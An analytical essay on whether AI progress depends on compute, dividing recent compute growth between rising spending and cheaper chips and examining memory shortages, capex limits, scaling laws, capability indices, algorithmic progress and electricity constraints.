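Much of the recent growth in compute has come from AI companies buying more chips, which they could keep doing even if chips stopped improving. The split between spending and cheaper chips matters to whether hardware could lead to a singularity, because human engineers kept Moore's Law going for decades, but no industry's spending can outgrow the world economy for long.

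### How Epoch AI measures the growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard from November 2026 gives four growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100. Computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

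The training figure counts the arithmetic done in each training run, for the top five models at any time. It rises if a developer uses more or better chips or trains for longer. For new capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips were sold, then converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also count chips on delivery, which may be some time before they are switched on.

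Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. Prices cover only the chip or module, not the server or the building. The uncertainty range for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year.

At 49% a year, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. But Epoch AI also gives a slower figure of 32% a year since the early 2010s, which is a doubling about every 2.5 years. This figure compares successive generations of chips. Epoch AI's database for this kind of comparison lists the data-sheet performance and release price of more than 180 AI processors.

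The faster figure covers only twelve quarters, including one large jump. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series ends right after this jump, in late 2025, when a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as in early 2023. If price-performance then stayed flat for a year, average growth over the longer period would fall to about 28% a year.

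The measured rate of improvement also depends on which chips are compared. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, so cost-effectiveness doubled every 1.7 years on average. However, some of that improvement is what Dettmers counts as a one-time gain, from adding circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers, which the P100 lacked.

### Dividing the growth between money and chips

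Because compute bought is spending multiplied by price-performance, the easiest way to divide up its growth is to take logarithms, which add:

ln(growth in compute) = ln(growth in spending) + ln(growth in price-performance)

Training compute grows 5-fold a year and spending on it grows 3.5-fold, so spending accounts for about 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5). The other 22% is a 1.43-fold annual rise in the training compute that a dollar buys. That rise reflects both lower chip prices and better use of the chips, since developers get more training from a dollar if their chips spend less time idle.

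For all new capacity, cheaper chips account for about 44% of the growth (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5, or 0.40 ÷ 0.92). The remaining 56% comes from spending on chips, which implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold each year, while their hardware costs doubled each year.

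| What grew | Period | Compute, per year | Spending, per year | Share from spending | Share from more compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 78% | 22% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2× | 76% | 24% |
| All new AI chips | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.7× (implied) | 56% | 44% |

Compute per dollar improved at nearly the same rate for training runs as for chips in general. Spending accounts for more of the compute growth in the largest training runs than in chips overall, because budgets for those runs grew about twice as fast as total chip spending. Leading developers were taking a larger part of the world's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while newly installed compute worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

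That can't go on indefinitely. If the compute used in a training run grows 5-fold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years. After that, training compute could grow no faster than chip production.

The 44% combines a price trend that starts in 2023 with a capacity trend that starts in 2024, and this mismatch also affects the result. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip spending make it possible to use the same years for both. Spending totaled about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

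| Chips bought | Spending | Price-performance | Compute | Share from price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 compared with 2023 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 15% |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 57% |

(The compute column multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so it does not exactly match the growth rates for 8-bit arithmetic.)

Higher spending drove most of the growth in 2024, but better chips drove more than half of it in 2025, even though Dettmers claimed that price-performance had peaked in 2018. Improvements in price-performance accounted for about 35% of growth over the two years. At their slower long-run rate of 32% a year, they would account for about 30% of the recent growth in new capacity. Roughly a third is a safer estimate than 44% for forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

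These shares don't show what caused the growth, because companies may spend more on computing when it gets cheaper. As an illustration, if every 1% improvement in price-performance led them to buy 2% more compute, falling prices would account for about 87% of the growth in new capacity, twice the 44% in the simple split.

The 2023 boom is evidence against spending responding so strongly to cheaper chips. Spending on chips roughly quadrupled between the first and last quarters of that year, although price-performance had barely changed. Companies were buying because AI products had suddenly become valuable, and they would probably have kept buying many chips at 2022 prices for several more years.

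### What peak speed leaves out

All of these figures use the peak speed on a chip's data sheet, but much AI work depends more on memory. This is especially true when an AI agent carries out a long task and keeps returning to the record of what it has already read and done. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that in long conversations this record takes up so much space that it strains a chip's fast memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200, for example, have the same peak speed. According to the think tank IFP, they contain the same processor, but the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five.

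In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that tries to include these other features by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already in memory, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, the speed of the links between chips, and how well the chip handles low-precision numbers. On this index one GB300 equals eight H200s, though its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

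Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's computing capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year (between 4.2 and 5.1, given uncertainty about chip sales), while its peak compute grew 2.6-fold. Both figures compare all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to the second quarter of 2025. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity but only 50% of the peak compute, so each FLOP on a Blackwell chip provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as a FLOP on the other chips.

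FLOP per dollar therefore understated the recent improvement in hardware for running agents. If spending accounted for 56% of the growth in raw compute, as in the earlier split, it accounted for about 35% of the growth in agentic capacity, because the additional growth in agentic capacity came from better hardware.

FLOP per dollar can also overstate progress, as it would have from 2017 to 2025 for work that spent most of its time waiting for memory. Raw performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, but Epoch AI finds that the memory bandwidth of chips made outside China (the rate at which memory can deliver data) rose only about 13% a year from 2017 to 2025.

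The 4.6-fold figure is a poor guide to future growth. The index is a theoretical estimate that leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated output. The move from Hopper to Blackwell chips was also unusually large, raising inference capacity per chip 8-fold. Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, to raise it about 2.2-fold.

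Buyers of AI care more about the cost of completing a task than about FLOP, and that cost has fallen far faster than the price of chips. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports another Epoch AI estimate, which tracks the cost of answering a graduate-level science question with a model that scores at least 81.25% on the test. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. On the same logarithmic scale, a 1.49-fold gain from chips explains about 16% of the fall. Most of the rest presumably comes from better software and smaller models. The estimate relies on one benchmark and on data since 2023, but even if the true rate were only 5-fold a year, chips would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

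### Custom chips and competition

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which on paper offer more performance per dollar than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 show Google's TPU v6e delivering 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, compared with 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300.

Most of this gap comes from how Epoch AI has to price the chips. Nvidia sells to other companies, so its prices include its own profit. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so the price in the data is what they pay their manufacturing partners. If Google had sold the TPU v6e at a 60% profit margin, the chip would have given an outside buyer no more performance per dollar than a GB300. The same would be true of Trainium2 at a margin of about 47%. Google and Amazon do save a lot of money by using their own chips,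 but this doesn't show that either company has found a much cheaper way to compute.

Whether these chips lower prices for everyone else depends on whether outsiders can buy them. Google and its partner Broadcom now sell TPUs directly to other companies, and Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. When Epoch AI adds those sales to its data at market prices, the measured price-performance of TPUs may fall even though the chips are no worse.

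There is little sign of a price war so far. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a small decline for a chip that Blackwell was replacing. Stronger competition could still cut prices substantially. If rivals forced a chip designer's gross margin down from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve, which equals 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate. But prices can't fall below the cost of production, so lower margins would bring a one-time gain without changing the long-run trend.

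### Shortages of memory and packaging

Competition between chip designers also lowers prices less when they all need the same scarce parts. An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins on a silicon base in a process called CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production.

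So memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited production that year. Suppliers have been expanding quickly. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. One memory maker estimates that sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Even so, an executive at Micron, one of the three main suppliers, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

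High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, so a memory shortage raises the price of compute even if processors keep improving. Part of a larger budget then goes to higher memory prices instead of more chips, so spending grows faster and price-performance grows more slowly. Price-performance still nearly doubled in 2025, so the shortage did not cancel the gains from Blackwell, but those gains would probably have been larger without it.

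The shortages also show that an easy source of growth is running out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI compute could grow so fast after 2022 because a huge chip industry already existed. Factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch some of that capacity to AI. Processor production still has room to switch, because AI uses only about an eighth of it, but packaging has very little. Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory, but the same factories supply phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand was already raising prices for those products in 2025. More and more of the growth will have to come from new factories, which take years to build.

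### How long spending can keep growing

The largest buyers of AI chips are the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital expenditure, the money they spend on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to spend 77% more on such assets in 2026 than they did in 2025.

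The illustrative table below shows when such spending would reach 5% of world output. It assumes that world output is $120 trillion in 2026, so the starting share is 0.6%, and that output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Annual growth in capital expenditure | Reaches 5% of world output | Spending in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | About 2030 | $7 trillion |
| 50% | About 2032 | $8 trillion |
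| 25% | About 2038 | $11 trillion |

The starting figure is approximate because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing but leaves out every other buyer. But halving it would delay the date in the top row by only slightly more than a year.

The 5% figure is not a hard limit, and investors have reasons to think spending could approach it. Epoch AI's brief finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. AI companies' income has also risen with their costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending implies about $40 billion a year, and Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), reported that the company's annualised revenue was well above that. Axios, in *OpenAI's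 annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), gave a similar revenue figure for OpenAI from unnamed sources. The possible market is much larger, because workers receive roughly half of world output. AI systems that did a tenth of the world's paid work at present wages would bring in about $6 trillion a year.

Sceptics can point out that the two companies' reported revenue adds up to about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four largest buyers planned to spend. Those buyers have several years to recover the cost, but not very many, because developers stop using a chip for frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release. If the assets bought in 2026 last five years on average, they cost $145 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit. If spending grew by 77% again the next year, the two years' purchases would together cost about $400 billion a year.

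Falling prices make it harder to earn that money back. Tom's Hardware observes that customers have little reason to stay loyal when a rival may soon offer something better and cheaper, so even the leading developer may not stay ahead long enough to make much profit. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to afford a frontier model, and argues that the spending has brought three of them no success.

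The revenue figures make the investors' case fairly strong for the next year or two, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030, when spending at this pace would need AI to earn trillions of dollars a year. AI could earn that much only if it had already taken over a large share of the world's paid work. Anyone who expects today's growth in compute to continue into the 2030s and produce transformative AI is therefore partly assuming the result. It could still happen if each improvement in AI brought in enough revenue, soon enough, to pay for the next round of chips.

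### If spending levels off

If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, the computing capacity they add each year would grow only as fast as price-performance. The table compares recent growth with Epoch AI's two estimates of growth from price-performance alone.

| Growth in new capacity | Annual rate | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, with rising budgets | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
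| Flat budgets, price trend since 2023 | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| Flat budgets, price trend since the early 2010s | 1.32× | 8.3 years | 25 years |

Davidson and colleagues equated a thousandfold rise in effective compute with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If budgets stayed flat, improvements in chips alone would take 17 to 25 years to produce a rise that large. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown 5-fold a year, a rate that produces a thousandfold rise in a little over four years.

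The slowdown would come gradually, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. If the world's stock of AI compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and annual spending then stopped growing, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and growth would then slow towards 1.49-fold a year. A developer could also keep its own training runs growing faster for a while by moving chips from other uses.

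Price-performance might not keep improving at the same pace either. Memory and packaging would probably become cheaper once supply caught up with demand, and chip designers would have to accept lower profits, so price-performance could improve unusually fast for a few years. After that, slower sales growth could slow the development of new chips, as in the cycle Thompson and Spanuth describe.

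## Whether more compute has meant more capable AI

Slower growth in compute would hold AI back only if capability depends on compute. People who think it does usually point to scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's errors from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as compute grew. A model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

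Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any added compute for a larger model. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow about equally, and built a model called Chinchilla that beat a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

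The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two larger, illustrative compute budgets. The last column shows the loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 6.5 |
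| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reliably removes about 29% of the remaining loss above 1.69, so each improvement is smaller than the last but takes ten times as much compute.

The formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.86 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are easy to predict, but finding a mistake in a proof may depend on a few hard ones. Also, after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can make it much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary writing.

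### Compute and capability since 2023

Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but the best models soon score close to 100% on any single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale:

expected score = σ(α(c − d))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

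METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it would succeed at in half of its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people, and has done so for more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people five hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

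| Year | Training compute, growth per year | New chip capacity, growth per year | Best ECI score so far | 50% time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5× | About 6× | 126 (GPT-4) | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 5× | 2.5× | 143 (o1) | 39 minutes (o1) |
| 2025 | 5× | 2.5× | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | 5× | 2.5× | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February) |

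The growth rates and ECI scores are Epoch AI's. Its figure for training compute is a single trend since 2020, so it can't show whether any one year was unusual. The horizons for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026) and predate a correction that lowered some recent values. The horizon for o1 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used an older set of tasks, and the latest horizon comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and has not published horizons for several newer models.

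Compute and capability both rose throughout, but capability began to rise faster while growth in new chip capacity slowed. The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models that answer without reasoning at length first. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year. METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. Over the same period, growth in new chip capacity fell from about 6-fold a year to 2.5-fold. Faster progress during this slowdown suggests that capability depends on more than the amount of compute.

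A time lag might explain the mismatch, but it would have to last several years, and developers seldom wait that long to use expensive chips. Companies have to install chips, train a model and test it before releasing it, so the chips sold in 2023 may have shown their effect in late 2024 and 2025. If the lag was that short, progress should have slowed by 2026, after two years of slower growth in capacity. Instead, the best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, which is still 14 or 15 points a year.

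Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the apparent speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which would mean a singularity in the mathematical sense. A pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models, predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For the time horizon, a straight line on this scale means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data don't rule out a hyperbola, but they give no particular reason to expect one.

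A fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The three measures that did show one are mostly about mathematics and code. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes the subjects easy to use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward successful attempts. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

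### How GPT-5 beat a larger training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was very likely smaller, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

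Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI moving compute from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to post-training, in which it practises tasks. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In 2024 they found ways to teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training, and get an equally good model for about a tenth of the price.

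OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because testing the methods at full size would have taken too much time and compute while competitors were catching up.

GPT-5 shows that the size of the final training run can be a poor guide to capability, but not that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of this paid for experiments. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Some of the compute that once would have gone into a larger model went into finding the new methods and running the models that used them.

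There is also evidence that scaling up pre-training, the older approach, still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, so a larger pre-training run was no longer the best use of its money.

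The new methods also have a limit. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep up their rate of increase for more than a year or two. The later end of that forecast is early 2027, and progress on the ECI had not slowed by September 2026.

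### Separating compute from better algorithms

Even a perfect correlation between compute and capability would not prove that compute caused the improvement, because AI companies acquired chips, money, researchers and better algorithms at the same time. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Capability could also correlate closely with the number of researchers.

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by comparing models that a developer built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, using the equation

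capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the algorithms. They found an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. That is about 9 points on the ECI's scale, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The three generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, or about 7 to 11 points.

The gain from more compute may shrink as models get larger. The Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters took nearly nine times as much compute as the one with 8 billion and scores 10 points higher on the ECI. The one with 405 billion took almost six times as much compute as the 70-billion model but scores only about 3.5 points higher. This may be partly because Meta trained all three on the same text, so the extra compute went only into more parameters, whereas Hoffmann's team advised increasing the data as well.

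Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, corrected for this when they measured the effect on time horizons. They used the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A 1% increase in training compute was associated with a 0.454% longer horizon, so tenfold compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though there was some sign of diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

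The same methods give estimates of algorithmic progress, the annual fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. An earlier study of text prediction by Ho and other colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put it at about 3-fold. Newer estimates are generally higher and very uncertain:

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5-fold a year | 1.9 to 37 |
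| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models, Llama 3.1 slope only | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Most of the spread comes from the uncertainty in k. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With k at 0.168, that gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If extra compute raises capability less than they assumed, k is smaller and better algorithms must account for more of the progress. Because k divides the exponent, a modest change in it changes the answer greatly. The Llama 3.1 models gave the smallest k and therefore the fastest algorithmic progress, but Ho and colleagues distrust that result because they can't explain why those models differ from the earlier ones.

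The estimates also measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers text prediction up to 2023, before reasoning models, while the newer estimates include gains from post-training. If better algorithms help more at large scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found for the transformer, no single rate applies to models of every size.

Algorithms account for a large share of recent progress even at the lower rates. Epoch AI says that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 21 points higher than GPT-4. With k at 0.168, three times the compute would explain only about 4 of those points. That estimate probably understates the role of compute, since k comes from ordinary pre-training and compute for reasoning training has recently brought larger gains. DeepSeek-V3, released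 five months after the largest Llama 3.1 model, scored 4 points higher with about a tenth of the compute.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The cost of running AI models is another way to compare chips with algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of many models between April 2024 and October 2025 and calculated how much it cost to complete a benchmark with each one. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics.

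Companies may also cut prices because of competition, without making their models cheaper to run. To reduce that effect, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, since competition among providers should already have pushed their prices close to cost. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. The researchers divided this by the improvement in hardware, about 1.4-fold a year, and attributed the remaining 3-fold annual improvement to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware explains slightly less than a quarter of the fall in prices.

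The result depends on which models the sample includes. Across all downloadable models, rather than only those offering the best value, the price of a given score on the science questions fell just 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware improved. The paper suggests that many developers were trying to make their models faster or better at other work. The rate also varied with difficulty, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models to 31-fold for the strongest. Some of the fastest falls may have come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If so, the large model's compute helped lower the small model's price.

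Falling prices have not made the best AI cheap to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because buyers moved to larger models that reason for longer.

### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments that also need compute. If compute and the horizon have both grown exponentially, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve that of the horizon.

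They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and then more slowly, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. One that succeeds on 80% of such tasks would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown.

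Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. In the main forecast, AI reaches a one-week horizon about two years late. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling-off in their data, the delay rose to seven years.

The forecast is useful mainly as a conditional one, because the model assumes that compute is the only thing holding back better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. AI researchers who could do more with the same experiments would matter much more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, but also that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. The latest measured horizons are already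 close to that length.

The model also fits recent history poorly. It treats the time horizon's growth rate as constant since 2019, but the horizon has recently been doubling faster, while growth in the world's new chip capacity has slowed. This doesn't refute the model, because OpenAI's research compute may have followed a different path from the world's chip sales. But it does suggest that new methods can change the relationship between compute and capability for at least a couple of years.

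### The value of chips ten times as cheap

If chips cost a tenth as much, a developer could train a model with ten times the compute for the same money. The estimates from models built with the same methods imply that this would raise the model's ECI score by 7 to 11 points and make its time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At the recent pace of progress, either gain would take roughly six to nine months.

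Price-performance takes roughly six to eight years to improve tenfold, so cheaper chips alone would add between 1 and 2 ECI points a year by allowing larger training runs, compared with the recent gain of 14 points a year. On this evidence, human-led hardware progress would keep making AI more capable, but at about a tenth of the present speed.

That estimate leaves out some of the benefits. Cheaper chips would also let developers run more experiments. Ten times as much compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon about fourfold, rather than 2.8-fold, based on Whitfill and colleagues' figures for how experiments improve algorithms. Developers could also run more copies of their models and let them reason for longer. The usefulness of an extra point on the ECI also varies. If a few more points were enough for AI to take over most research, they would matter far more than the same number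 did in 2024.

A developer could narrow the uncertainty considerably by training a series of models with the same current recipe, including reinforcement learning, using between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It would adjust the amount of data to suit each model's size and test every model on the same long tasks. This would measure the direct effect of compute on modern systems instead of on Llama models from 2023 and 2024. To measure the indirect effect, the developer could give similar research teams different amounts of compute for a year and compare how much their algorithms improved.

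A natural slowdown in compute growth would test the whole relationship between compute and capability. If compute grew half as fast for two or three years while progress on the ECI stayed near 14 points a year, compute could not be as important as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. Researchers would probably notice a large change in the rate of progress fairly soon. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of that rate within two to three months, although it raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

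If the slowdown happened because investors lost confidence, companies would hire fewer researchers as well as buy fewer chips, and nobody could tell which cut had held back AI progress. A shortage of electricity would better isolate the effect of compute, because companies could keep hiring researchers while they waited for power.

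## Whether electricity and cooling will stop the growth

AI chips need electricity and cooling, so a shortage of either could hold back compute however cheap chips become. Some companies are already waiting for power. In August 2026 the Texas grid operator delayed its review of new data centre connections, with requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts in its queue, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough for about a million American homes.

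### How electricity use has grown with compute

Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, so their efficiency doubles roughly every two years. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, at 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in power:

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8

Each year's new chips therefore need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's did.

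The largest machines have followed a similar path. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the peak power of the ten leading AI supercomputers doubled every year (uncertainty range 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold). Their energy efficiency, measured at 16-bit precision and counting cooling and other equipment, improved 1.34-fold a year. More recently, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* and its data on the largest sites. Those rates are 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, and the ratio between them is again about 1.4.

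The power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so spending ten times as much on chips takes about ten times as much power. In the first section's illustrative case, $1 billion of chips draws 40 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips account for about 40% of a data centre's power, so the whole site needs about 100 megawatts. Data centres with $100 billion of these chips would need about 10 gigawatts, roughly a ninth of the Texas grid's record demand.

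Cheaper chips could make electricity a bigger obstacle to growth. If competition halved the price of a chip without changing its design, the same budget would buy twice as many chips, which would need twice the electricity.
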